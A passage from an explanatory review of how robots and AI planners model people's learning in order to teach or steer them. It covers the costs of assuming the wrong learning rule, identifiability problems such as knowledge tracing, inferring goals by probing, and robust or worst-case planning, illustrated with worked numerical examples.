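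Letting people practise also discards information that a correct learner model could use. In another of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If both actions are equally likely to lead to an apple, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about their tastes. But a learner who gets an apple and then repeats the action probably likes apples. An observer who sees the fruit can infer this, but only by modelling how the person learns.

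### When a static reading is good enough

For an observer who only watches, ignoring learning may add little error in the long run if the person learns well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who uses no learning rule and predicts in every round that the best option is the one the person chose in the previous round. The observer's mistake in each round therefore matches the person's mistake one round earlier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret is at most 30, the observer's is at most 31.

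Watching a learner, like watching an expert, can show which option is best without showing how much better it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the learner's regret per round goes to zero can't be sure of working out the difference. For example, someone who always chooses the same option has no regret if they like it much more than the others, but also has none if they like all the options equally.

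An observer can learn more if the person always chooses by a softmax with a known β and the person's estimates approach the true values. The observer can then treat the overall choice frequencies as if they came from a fixed softmax and work backwards to the values. Suppose β = 5 and an experienced person chooses one of two options 80 per cent of the time, which implies a difference in value of 0.28. If the person split their first 20 choices evenly and then chose at the experienced rate, the observer would estimate a difference of about 0.12 after 40 choices and 0.27 after 1,000. The estimate improves because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

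These guarantees depend on the person getting enough experience of the options. An observer doesn't interfere with that, but a robot that decides which arm to pull can prevent it, as in the example where the pair got stuck. A planner that uses a static model of the person also has no reason to try to change their mind, as with Tian and colleagues' static assistant.

Static models are practical because they need less data. A learner model adds at least a starting belief and a learning rate, which the planner has to estimate from the same few choices. People also tend to learn most when they are new to something, when the planner has seen the fewest of their choices.

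### Evidence from reviewers and shoppers

*From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) tested static and changing models on 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films. The static recommender gave each user and item fixed hidden features and predicted ratings from how well these matched. The new model used five versions of this recommender, one for each level of experience. Users could move up the levels at their own pace but never down. The new model's average squared error was 14 per cent lower than the static recommender's on users' latest reviews and 17 per cent lower on randomly chosen ones.

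Users at the highest experience level were the easiest to predict in four of the five datasets. On the wine site, the prediction error for these users was less than half the error for users at the lowest level. This supports using static models for experienced people. But McAuley and Leskovec could not fit separate learning paths for newcomers, and treated everyone with fewer than 50 ratings as a single group.

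The model improved predictions most for films, cutting the error by 24 per cent on the latest reviews and 35 per cent on random ones. By contrast, *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (2022) suggests that assuming constant preferences may be reasonable for films, because long-term interests dominate, but is less credible for fashion. McAuley and Leskovec think the model helped most with films because the film reviewers had a wider range of experience, while people who join a beer-rating site probably know a lot about beer already. If so, a designer should consider how experienced the users are, as well as what they are choosing.

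However, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with learning. Users could stay at one level throughout, so the five levels may partly separate people whose tastes had always differed.

Lasting differences between people can look like learning. Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A 90 per cent of the time, the other half buy brand B 90 per cent of the time, and nobody learns anything from their purchases. Half of all first purchases are of brand A, but 82 per cent of the people who buy A first buy it again on their next trip. A model that assumes everyone started with the same beliefs will wrongly attribute this difference to people learning to like A from one purchase.

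*Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* studied this problem using survey answers and purchase records from the same shoppers. Without the survey answers, the learning model "vastly overstated" how much people learned about packaged goods. The brand beliefs people reported in the survey predicted their choices quite well. This is the best evidence here for using a static model with experienced buyers, though it also shows that asking people about their preferences is useful.

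Another analysis of shopping records, *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, found that Bayesian learning models predicted detergent purchases better than alternatives such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent purchases more weight. But exponential smoothing also lets past experience affect choices, so the comparison supports the Bayesian account of learning but provides little evidence about whether a static model would have been adequate.

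Even experts may change how they decide. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, point out that medical practice evolves as clinicians learn more. They developed a method to estimate how the importance of eight factors, such as age and weight difference, changed in US decisions about who received donated livers. Their data cover patients registered from 1995 to 2020. A static model fitted to all 25 years would mix old and new practice.

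A static model that predicts purchases well can still be a poor guide to changing them. *Learning Models*, a review of this kind of research, explains that when consumers are learning, demand depends on what they know as well as what they like, so advertising can change it. The detergent study found that shoppers avoided unfamiliar brands because they disliked the risk. In a static model, this would look like dislike of the brands themselves, and a planner using the model would find no benefit in free samples.

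## Assuming the wrong learning rule

A planner that expects people to learn can still be wrong about how they learn, and its teaching may then be worse than leaving them alone. In the lag example, the true lag was 1 and the person expected none. The planner showed them a lag of 5 because it assumed they would move a fifth of the way towards whatever they saw. If they really move half of the way, they end up expecting a lag of 2.5. Their error has grown from 1 to 1.5, while one natural trial would have cut it to 0.5.

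Someone else might think a lag of 5 is a glitch and ignore it. They would then learn nothing from that trial, though they would have learned something from a natural one.

The overshoot is easy to repair here. Once the robot behaves naturally again, the person halves their error on every trial, so two extra trials more than make up for the bad lesson. The mistake is more serious if the planner treats the lesson as successful and immediately gives the person a task in which errors have serious consequences.

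### Stronger lessons need more accurate models

If the planner misjudges the learning rate α by 0.1, its prediction for the first trial is off by 0.1 when it shows a lag of 1, and by 0.5 when it shows a lag of 5. Exaggerating the lag therefore increases the planner's error by the same factor as it increases how much the learner learns.

The first four plans in the table would each bring a person with a learning rate of 0.2 exactly to the right answer. In the last plan, the robot doesn't exaggerate at all.

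| Plan | Final error if α = 0.1 | Final error if α = 0.2 | Final error if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial with a lag of 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Two trials with a lag of 2.78 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Five trials with a lag of 1.49 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Ten trials with a lag of 1.12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Ten natural trials | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Natural trials move the person's estimate towards the truth and can't make it overshoot at any learning rate between 0 and 1. A single exaggerated trial leaves the estimate further from the truth than it started if the person learns more than twice as fast as the planner assumed. Slow learners still benefit, since one trial with a lag of 5 teaches them most of what ten natural trials would. The planner therefore has to weigh the time saved with slow learners against the possible harm to fast ones.

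### Different mistakes about the same person

A planner that assumes 0.2 in place of 0.5 has the right rule with the wrong parameter, and more data from natural trials would correct it. The person who ignores a lag of 5 follows a different rule, and natural trials may never reveal this. The gap between the expected and actual lag is at most 1 on those trials, so someone who dismisses only gaps above 3 behaves exactly like someone who dismisses none. The simulated threshold learner of Tian and colleagues ignores small gaps instead, so it needs the exaggeration that the person who ignores large gaps would dismiss.

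A planner that correctly assumes the average learning rate can still be wrong about every user. Suppose half of all users have a learning rate of 0.1 and half have 0.5. A planner that assumes the average of 0.3 will show a lag of 3.33 to bring users' estimates to 1. The slow learners end at 0.33 and the fast ones at 1.67. The average estimate is exactly 1, so the pooled results show no error even though every user's estimate is off by 0.67.

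An error in the choice rule can lead the planner to correct a belief that was already right. The robot arm user whose commands equal 78 per cent of the distance to the target may think the arm responds half as strongly as it does, or may mind effort less than the planner assumes. Suppose the planner wrongly infers the first. To raise the believed strength from 0.5 to the true value of 1 in a single trial, at a learning rate of 0.2, it makes the arm respond three times as strongly as normal. But the person already believed the strength was 1, so the trial raises their belief to 1.4. They reduce their commands to 62 per cent of the distance, which is what the planner expects from someone with the correct belief, so it would count the lesson as a success.

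People may also change how they learn once they notice that the robot is steering them. Someone who works out that the robot exaggerates fivefold can divide whatever they see by five. They then treat a lag of 5 as 1 and, at a learning rate of 0.2, move their expectation only to 0.2. If the robot stops exaggerating but they keep dividing, they treat the natural lag of 1 as 0.2. Since that matches their expectation, they stop learning. The planner causes this change, so no record of how people learned before it was in use could have predicted it. Some hallway participants did adjust to a planner's behavior, standing their ground because the robot had given way before.

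These errors can interact. Nyberg and colleagues ran further simulations in which the doctor's prediction program left out the constant term of its formula, so it no longer worked as the doctor assumed. The doctor could still learn something useful from the program, but a wrong belief about the patients' characteristics, which had made no difference when the program was correct, could now lead to harm. Testing a model's assumptions one at a time can miss such interactions.

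### How much a mistake can cost

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, proved that the harm to teaching is limited for only some errors in a teacher's model. Their learner gives each possible rule a score and guesses a rule with probability proportional to its score. When an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, so η acts as a learning rate.

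Suppose there is one right rule and one wrong one, and the teacher wants the learner to guess the wrong one less than 1 per cent of the time. If the two start with equal scores and η is 0.5, seven examples that contradict the wrong rule are enough, reducing the chance of a wrong guess to 0.8 per cent. If the wrong rule in fact started with twice the score of the right one, the chance after seven examples is 1.5 per cent. If the starting scores were equal but η was really 0.2, it is 17 per cent.

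The general bound for a wrong starting belief is

learner's error ≤ ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

where ε is the error the teacher was aiming for, and the teacher's estimate of each starting probability is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value. In the example, the last factor is 2. No such bound exists for the learning rate. However small the teacher's mistake about η, Devidze and colleagues can construct a task in which the learner ends up with an error of at least one half.

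That is a worst case, but their simulations showed the same difference in a more ordinary task, where learners had to tell moths from butterflies in a set of 160 images. Teaching still worked well when the teacher was wrong about what the learners knew at the start. But when the teacher overestimated η, the learners could be left with large errors, and when it underestimated η, it could show them far too many examples.

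In the two-rule example, a teacher who assumes η is 0.2 when it is really 0.5 will show 21 examples instead of seven. Underestimating the learning rate was the dangerous mistake in the lag example, but here it only wastes time, because the examples are all accurate and the learner can't overshoot. Devidze and colleagues found that most of the damage came from stopping at the wrong time rather than choosing the wrong examples. A teacher that checked the learner's progress could avoid much of it.

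A mistake about the learning rule may matter less when a planner chooses among a few options, because it does no harm unless it changes the choice. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) studied a doctor who learns the coefficients of independent tests. In their example, three tests have true coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. An AI that ignored these beliefs would show all three tests, for an expected squared error of 0.2525. Showing no tests would give 0.14. The best choice for a single patient is to show the last two, which reduces the error to 0.0925.

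Showing the most informative test makes the prediction worse as long as the doctor's coefficient for it is above 0.6. The AI could therefore misjudge this coefficient by almost 0.2 and still be right to leave the test out. A smaller misjudgement, of just over 0.05, could lead it to leave out the least informative test too, but this mistake would raise the prediction error only from 0.0925 to 0.1. Noti and colleagues give a general tolerance of this kind for errors about the doctor's beliefs and learning rate, which is wide when the options differ greatly in value.

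In the same example, a wrong assumption about how the doctor learns can increase the total loss. If the doctor learns a test's coefficient after using it once, showing all three tests leads to a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Over three patients, this is better than showing only the last two tests, which leads to a total loss of 0.2725. But if the doctor never updates their beliefs, the total loss is 0.7575 with all three tests and 0.2775 with only two. An AI that wrongly assumes the doctor learns would therefore show all three tests and incur the larger loss.

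### Assuming only that people learn well

A planner that assumes only that a person's regret per round goes to zero doesn't have to choose a specific learning rule. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that, if the planner doesn't know the person's payoffs, this assumption isn't enough for it to earn as much as it would by moving first in a Stackelberg game. Earlier work had shown that a planner that knows the payoffs can come close to earning that much against any such learner.

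In the theorem, the planner knows that one of two sets of payoffs is correct. Whatever method it uses, some learner whose regret per round goes to zero will leave it with a permanent loss per round under one of the two sets. Steering becomes possible again in two cases where the planner knows more about the learning rule. In one, the learner has two options and always shifts towards the better one. In the other, the learner follows a particular update rule whose step sizes the planner knows. The planner can then infer the payoffs from how the learner's choices change. If it assumed the wrong step sizes, it could presumably infer the wrong payoffs.

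The analysis also shows that an optimal plan can be fragile, because the best commitment generally leaves the learner exactly indifferent between two responses. Suppose a planner assumes that a driver gives way only to a car that is assertive at least 60 per cent of the time. If the planner is designed to make the driver give way with as little assertiveness as possible, it will make the car assertive exactly 60 per cent of the time. But if the driver's true threshold is 62 per cent, the driver will stop giving way altogether. Zhang and colleagues' planner therefore keeps a safety margin.

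The learner in the theorem behaves in whatever way is worst for the planner, which few people would do. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner may accept some regret to keep its payoffs hidden, and someone who has noticed the steering would have a reason to do this. Uncertainty about the environment seems to be less of an obstacle than uncertainty about the learner. In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a planner who doesn't understand the environment pays a large group of learners to explore it, and both the planner's payments and its distance from the goal become negligible per round.

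### Robots trained for a different learner

In the assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues tested each trained robot on every kind of simulated learner, including those it was not trained for. The table shows how much each robot changed the learner's total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no help. The last row gives unweighted averages over the five learners.

| Actual learner | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes win-stay-lose-shift | Robot assumes Thompson sampling | Robot assumes upper credible limit | Robot assumes Gittins index |
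|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 |
| Upper credible limit, with noise | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.76 |

An ε-greedy learner gained 2.13 from a robot with the correct model and lost 2.20 with one that modeled it as an upper-credible-limit learner. Every wrong assumption about this learner did harm. The reverse mistake was much less serious, as an upper-credible-limit learner still gained 1.76 from a robot that modeled it as ε-greedy. Of the 20 mismatched pairs, 11 left the learner worse off than it would have been without help. Four of those involved the Gittins learner, which did not benefit even from a robot with the correct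 model.

The robot that assumed an ε-greedy learner helped all four learners that had much room to improve, and it also slightly helped a noisily optimal person. It had the highest average of the five robots and the smallest worst-case loss, so it is a sensible choice for a designer who knows only that a user resembles one of these learners. But the ranking depends on which learners the designer considers. If most users resembled the upper-credible-limit learner, the robot trained for Thompson sampling would do better.

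The robot trained for the Gittins index usually made performance worse. Chan and colleagues write that it "hurts performance across the board", but in their table the upper-credible-limit learner gains 0.74 from it.

Small differences in the table mean little. The upper-credible-limit learner gained slightly more from the Thompson-sampling robot than from the robot trained on it, and the Thompson-sampling learner gained slightly more from the win-stay-lose-shift robot than from its own. This could not happen if each robot had the best possible policy for the learner it was trained on. Some of the losses may therefore come from imperfect training rather than from the wrong learner model.

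### Teaching people how a car drives

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, compared learner models by how well real people learned from examples chosen with each model. People watched a simulated self-driving car and had to learn the fixed weights it gave to factors such as distance from other cars and progress towards its goal. The planner searched 21,216 traffic situations for the ones in which the car's behaviour would teach the assumed learner most.

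The simplest learner model was *exact inference*. It ruled out any weights under which another path would have been even slightly better than the one the car took. A single well-chosen example was enough to teach this learner the true weights. The other models were approximate, and allowed for people who can't tell similar paths apart. They differed in whether "similar" paths had similar rewards, were close together on the road, or followed the same general manoeuvre. They also differed in whether the learner ruled out weights that didn't fit or only considered them less likely.

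Machine teaching research usually assumes that learners reason without error. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) object that people and language models make mistakes, and propose choosing examples that will probably lead such learners to an approximately correct answer. Suppose a lesson has to rule out five wrong rules, each contradicted by a different example, and the learner misses each contradiction 20 per cent of the time. The learner rules out all five 33 per cent of the time if the teacher shows each example once, and 82 per cent of the time if the teacher shows each one twice. Telle and colleagues' experiment was small and used language models, so it doesn't show how often people make such errors.

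In Huang and colleagues' simulations, an exact learner learned equally well from every set of examples, even one from random situations. The approximate learners learned very little from the random set. Choosing examples for an approximate learner therefore did not reduce how much an exact learner learned, though it took more examples.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. Each person watched the examples chosen for one learner model, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and reported their confidence. Most of the approximate models taught people little better than exact inference did. The best one assumed that people compare positions on the road and rule out weights that don't fit. It did significantly better than exact inference (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues singled it out because it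 had scored highest, so this p-value overstates the evidence. The model did not significantly outperform eight examples from random situations (p = 0.23).

People also made a mistake that Huang and colleagues had not built into any of the models. Those who saw the car merge behind another car but never in front of one tended to think it would always merge behind, and they predicted merges in front less well than people who had seen neither kind of merge. They may have assumed the examples showed everything the car does, as children did after a complete lesson about a toy, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

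Huang and colleagues responded by adding examples until people had seen every manoeuvre. With this addition, the best model's examples beat the random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples of every manoeuvre did not (p = 0.159). Showing more examples does not explain the improvement, since the number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03). The experiment gives some support to modelling people's imprecise judgement, but checking that the lesson covered every manoeuvre seems to have mattered about as much.

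### Why predicted gains may be too high

A general argument gives reason to distrust a planner's own forecast of how well it will influence people:

1. The planner chooses the plan that its learner model rates highest.
2. The highest-rated plans tend to give people experiences that are rare in the data.
3. The data come from people whom nobody was steering.
4. The planner's predicted gains will therefore be too high.

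Choosing the highest-rated plan is enough to inflate the forecast, even if the model's errors are as often too low as too high, because the planner never tries the plans that its model underrates. Suppose ten plans would each raise a pupil's score by 10 points, and the forecasts are typically off by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 13 on average. The pupil loses nothing, because all the plans are equally good, but a school that bought the system expecting a gain of 13 points would get only 10.

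Rare experiences make the problem worse because the model's errors about them are larger. Suppose the planner can also choose from ten unusual plans. Each of these would raise the score by 10 points too, but the forecasts for them are typically off by 6. The planner will nearly always choose an unusual plan, and the forecast for the plan it chooses will average about 19.

The task and the objective determine whether the highest-rated plans are unusual. In the lag example, the linear rule favours a large exaggeration. Tian and colleagues' planner incurs a penalty for changing the person's commands, and a heavier penalty would keep it closer to situations in the data. The AI in Noti and colleagues' model can choose which test results a doctor sees but can't exaggerate them.

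Data from unsteered people can still be informative if their experiences varied enough. Dezfouli and colleagues' button-press data included rewards in many different orders, while the 12 people in Tian and colleagues' data had experienced only the arm's natural drift. The premise doesn't apply to methods such as RILI, in which the robot keeps learning while it interacts with its partners. The robot can then observe how people respond to being influenced, although what it learns may not apply to the next person.

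The clearest evidence for the conclusion comes from Dezfouli and colleagues' button-press experiment, where the result was 76.4 per cent in simulation and 70 per cent with people, though differences between the two groups of people could explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues' study provides a more extreme case. Their exact-inference model predicted that one example would reveal the car's weights completely, but people taught this way seemed to do worse than those who saw random examples. The model had not been fitted to any data, so a wrong learning rule can inflate a forecast even without the problem of fitting to unsteered data.

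A gain can be real even if the model overstates it. People in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment chose the target much more often than chance, and Tian and colleagues' model, fitted to people who had learned without help, improved other people's commands. But Tian and colleagues did not report how large an improvement the model had predicted for those people, so their experiment can't show how much the model overstated the benefit.

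## Identifying a person's learning rule and planning under doubt

A planner could avoid some of these errors by finding out how a person learns before trying to influence them. This is possible only if the learning rule is *identifiable*, meaning the planner can tell it apart from the alternatives by observing the person's behaviour. Two learner models that predict the same behaviour will fit it equally well, even if only one is right.

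Suppose two people choose between buttons A and B by value updating with a softmax, and both start by valuing each button at zero. The slow learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and a choice sensitivity β of 10. The fast learner has a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 2. One reward from A raises its value to 0.1 for the slow learner and 0.5 for the fast one. Both values become 1 when multiplied by β, so each person has a 73 per cent chance of pressing A next. The table continues the example, where "failures" are presses of A that earn nothing.

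| What A has given so far | Slow learner presses A next | Fast learner presses A next |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | 73% | 73% |
| Two rewards | 87% | 82% |
| Ten rewards | 99.9% | 88% |
| Ten rewards, then three failures | 99% | 56% |
| Ten rewards, then ten failures | 91% | 50% |

If the planner saw only people who had just had two rewards, it would need about 300 choices to favour the slow model by 20 to 1, assuming that model was correct. Yet the planner needs a different plan for each model. If it wants the person to keep pressing A after the rewards stop, it can leave the slow learner alone for a while, but the fast learner will be choosing almost at random after three failures.

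Some models remain indistinguishable however much data the planner has. If a person values each reward at 2 instead of 1, all their learned values double, and halving β produces the same choices in every situation. The planner can still predict what the person will press but can't infer from those presses how much the person values the rewards.

### The dispute over knowledge tracing

Beck and Chang argued in 2007 that knowledge tracing, the model that many tutoring programs use, has this problem. In the earlier example, a pupil had a 30 per cent chance of knowing the skill at the start, and guesses succeeded 20 per cent of the time. If instead no pupil knows the skill at the start but guesses succeed 41 per cent of the time, with everything else unchanged, the percentage of pupils who answer correctly matches the earlier example on every question. In both cases it is 41 per cent on the first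 question, 48 per cent on the second and 55 per cent on the third.

After three correct answers, the chance that a pupil knows the skill is 0.99 with the original parameters and 0.64 with the alternative ones, so a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would move on in the first case and set more practice in the second.

Doroudi and Brunskill replied in 2017 that the parameters are identifiable, under mild conditions, from each pupil's own sequence of answers. Pupils who get the first question right have a 70 per cent chance of getting the second right under the original parameters, but only a 48 per cent chance under the alternative ones, where a correct first answer is always a lucky guess. This difference doesn't show in the average curve. They suggested that implausible fitted parameters may arise because pupils don't learn in the way the model assumes. In that case, more data would only increase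 the planner's confidence in the wrong values.

### Parameters that do not carry over

Ideally, a planner would measure someone's learning rate on one task and use it on others. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) point out in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* that average learning rates for similar groups of adults have ranged from 0.05 to 0.7 across studies.

Those studies tested different people, so Eckstein, Master and colleagues gave the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, three tasks in one session (*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, 2022). In the first, people learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for coins in two boxes, only one of which paid out at any time, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the third, they learned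 which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always accurate.

The average learning rate after a good outcome was 0.22 for the butterflies, 0.77 for the boxes and 0.07 for the pictures. These averages differed more between tasks than individual rates did within a task. If a planner in the lag example assumed a rate of 0.22 for someone whose rate was 0.77, it would show them a lag of 4.5 and leave them expecting 3.5 instead of 1.

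Part of the contrast comes from differences between the models. The picture-task model had a separate component for working memory, which can account for fast learning that would otherwise raise the learning rate. But differences between people also carried over only weakly from task to task. After adjusting for age, someone's learning rate in the butterfly task slightly predicted their rate in each of the other two (standardised coefficients of 0.13 and 0.23), while the box and picture tasks did not predict each other. The randomness of people's choices followed the same pattern, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.19.

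Learning rates after bad outcomes did not carry over between tasks at all. In one task an empty box may just be bad luck, while in another a wrong button is always a mistake, so it makes sense to react differently to the two. Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people who kept the same parameters in every task, and their method detected the agreement. Most of the correlations in the human data were significantly lower than the simulated ones, so fitting errors don't explain the result.

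A learning rate from another task is therefore at best a rough first guess. A planner may also change the rate by intervening, because a schedule that makes rewards rarer or less regular changes how much the person can learn from each one.

### When the learning rule absorbs a choice bias

A planner that assumes the wrong choice rule can mistake a person who already knows the truth for one who can't learn. Suppose a user of the robot arm knows exactly how strongly it responds, but thinks only one step ahead. With the costs from the earlier example, they will use commands equal to 50 per cent of the distance to the target, while a far-sighted person would use 62 per cent. A planner that assumes they are far-sighted will infer that they think the arm responds 1.5 times as strongly as it does.

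The arm then behaves normally on every trial, and the person keeps using 50 per cent because their belief was already correct. The planner can fit this behaviour only with a learning rule that leaves a belief of 1.5 unchanged after the person sees a strength of 1. It would conclude that ordinary experience can't correct this person, and would try harder to correct an error that doesn't exist.

Tian and colleagues warn that their transformer could produce this distortion. A simpler rule, such as one that always moves the belief a fixed fraction towards the observation, would often fit such data badly, which would alert the researcher to the problem. A flexible network can fit the data well, so the researcher may not notice it. One safeguard is to measure the person's belief without using the choice rule. If a researcher asked this person to predict how far the arm would move after a given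 command, the person would answer correctly.

### Learning what an improving agent wants

How someone's behaviour changes can also be evidence of what they want. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) infer an agent's rewards by assuming that its policy improves over time. They model each improvement as a step of *entropy-regularised policy iteration*, in which the agent evaluates each action under its current policy, then shifts towards the better ones while staying somewhat random.

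The calculation is easiest to follow with the related assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), that the agent changes its policy in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. For a choice between two options, one step is

θ ← θ + α × p(1 − p) × d

where p is the probability of choosing the first option, θ is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), α is the learning rate and d is how much better the first option is. Suppose p goes from 50 to 52.5 per cent, which raises θ from 0 to 0.1. If α is 1, d must be 0.4. A static observer who assumed a softmax with β = 5 would see someone almost indifferent between the options, and would estimate d as 0.02.

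If α were 0.5, the same change would mean that d was 0.8. Only the product of α and d affects behaviour, so watching for longer would not show which values are right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows the learning rate. An observer who doesn't know α can still tell which option is better. In experiments by Jacq and colleagues, an observer that maximised the inferred rewards could outperform the agent it had watched.

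The agents in those experiments were reinforcement learning programs. People sometimes get worse for a while, such as when they are tired. A method that treats every change as an improvement could mistake such a lapse for a preference.

### Keeping several rules in play

A planner can treat the learning rule as part of the hidden state and keep a probability for each candidate rule. In the lag example, suppose the person is equally likely to have a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.5. After one natural trial, the slow learner expects a lag of 0.1 and the fast one expects 0.5. If the person's next command reveals this expectation with a typical error of 0.2, the planner can pick the right rate 84 per cent of the time and adjust the next lesson to that rate.

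Researchers have tried this on people with the table-carrying robot and some of the autonomous cars. In both cases, the candidates were variations on one assumed model.

The method can fail badly if the true rule is not among the candidates. A person with a learning rate of 0.25 expects a lag of 0.25 after the natural trial, which is closer to the slow learner's 0.1 than to the fast learner's 0.5. With enough readings of that expectation, the planner would become almost certain that the rate was 0.1. It would then show a lag of 9.1 to finish the lesson, and the person would end up expecting a lag of about 2.5.

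*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of candidate learning rules to plan payments to a group of learners. In one of its games, two players each choose to hunt or gather. They get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4. Hunting is better only when the other player hunts more than two thirds of the time. If both start by hunting half the time, hunting earns 2.5 on average and gathering earns 3, so they tend to drift towards gathering.

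A bonus of more than 0.5 for hunting would reverse the drift, and the planner could stop paying once both players hunted often enough. How long that takes depends on how they learn. The planner can simulate every rule on its list but gets only one attempt with the real players. It looks for the strategy that maximises the average, over all the rules, of

w × (how well the players' final behaviour meets the goal) − total payments

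where w sets the importance of the goal. The strategy can depend on everything the planner has seen so far, so the planner can pay a little, see how the players respond and adjust. With a short list, it keeps a probability for each rule. With a long list, exact planning becomes too hard, so it explores first and then uses what it has learned.

Huang and colleagues prove that if w is large enough and a sufficiently good strategy exists, the plan comes close to the goal whichever rule on the list is true. Both conditions get stricter as the list grows. The planner in their model sees the players' exact probabilities of hunting, whereas real people would reveal only one choice at a time.

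Huang and colleagues assume that a learner's next policy depends only on its current policy and the rewards, which rules out learners like those in the two-process model of movement. They tested their algorithms in simulated games, not on people.

### Acting to find out

The planner can identify a person's learning rule sooner if it chooses actions that people with different rules would respond to differently. In the lag example, showing a lag of 2 instead of 1 on the first trial moves the slow learner's expectation to 0.2 and the fast learner's to 1. With the same error in reading the person's expectation, the planner now picks the right rate 98 per cent of the time. This *probing action* also teaches, because it brings the fast learner to the right answer of 1. A lag of 5 would separate the two learners better, but would take the fast learner's expectation past the right answer, to 2.5.

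For the two-button learners, giving ten rewards and then three failures is a good test of their learning rule. If the slow model is correct, about six choices made at that point would, on average, favour it by 20 to 1. After two rewards, it would take about 300 choices to reach the same odds.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a robot that probes for a person's goal. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of policies that a person with that goal might follow. It scores a situation by

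disagreement = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

summed over all pairs of goals, where πᵢ is the average policy for goal i and D measures how much two policies differ in the next action they predict. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks actions that lead to high disagreement while still helping with the task.

In a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, the robot first did jobs that many recipes shared, such as fetching water. This left the person to take the steps that revealed which dish they were making. The recipes averaged 18.7 steps, and the pair needed an average of 0.7 extra steps. They needed about 7 extra steps when the robot tried to gain as much information as possible about the goal, and 11 when it inferred the goal without steering the person.

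Ghose and colleagues also demonstrated the method on real robots, in the kitchen and in a game of hide-and-seek, but one of the researchers played the human partner. They assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout.

A planner could use the same score to compare learning rules. For the two-button learners, with D as the difference between their probabilities of pressing A, disagreement is zero after one reward and 0.43 after ten rewards and three failures. But probing someone's learning rule also changes what they have learned. After ten rewards, the person strongly prefers A, and the planner can't return them to their starting point to try something else.

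### Testing a plan on several learners

A planner that can't identify a person's learning rule may still find a plan that works for several possible rules. In 2017, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed the *robust evaluation matrix* to help find such plans. Each row of the matrix is a teaching policy and each column is a learner model. Researchers simulate every policy on every model and look for one that does well on all the models, not just the one it was designed for. This takes more computing time but doesn't require more pupils.

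Doroudi and colleagues applied the matrix to earlier experiments to show how it could have helped predict which policies would work. But the matrix can't reveal an error that all the models share. The fractions tutor probably had such an error, since the researchers had fitted all the models to data from quite different pupils.

*Worst-case planning* uses such a matrix to pick the policy with the best result in its worst column. This can make the planner far too cautious. Each robot that Chan and colleagues trained for the assistive bandit left at least one type of learner worse off, so a worst-case planner would instead choose a robot that does nothing, because that leaves nobody worse off.

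A less cautious planner minimises the largest *shortfall*, the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible for the same learner. Doing nothing has a shortfall of up to 3.75, which is what the win-stay-lose-shift learner would have gained from the right robot. The robot that assumed an ε-greedy learner has a shortfall of at most 2.81, so this planner would choose that robot. Under either approach, the choice depends on which learners the designer puts in the matrix.

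In 2024, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy used worst-case planning to design a robot that influences a person only when it would still have a safe way out if the person reacted differently than predicted. In simulations of a shared table-top task, it was less cautious than a robot that treated the person as a worst-case opponent. The researchers aimed to prevent collisions and did not model how people learn over time.

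### Falling back when predictions fail

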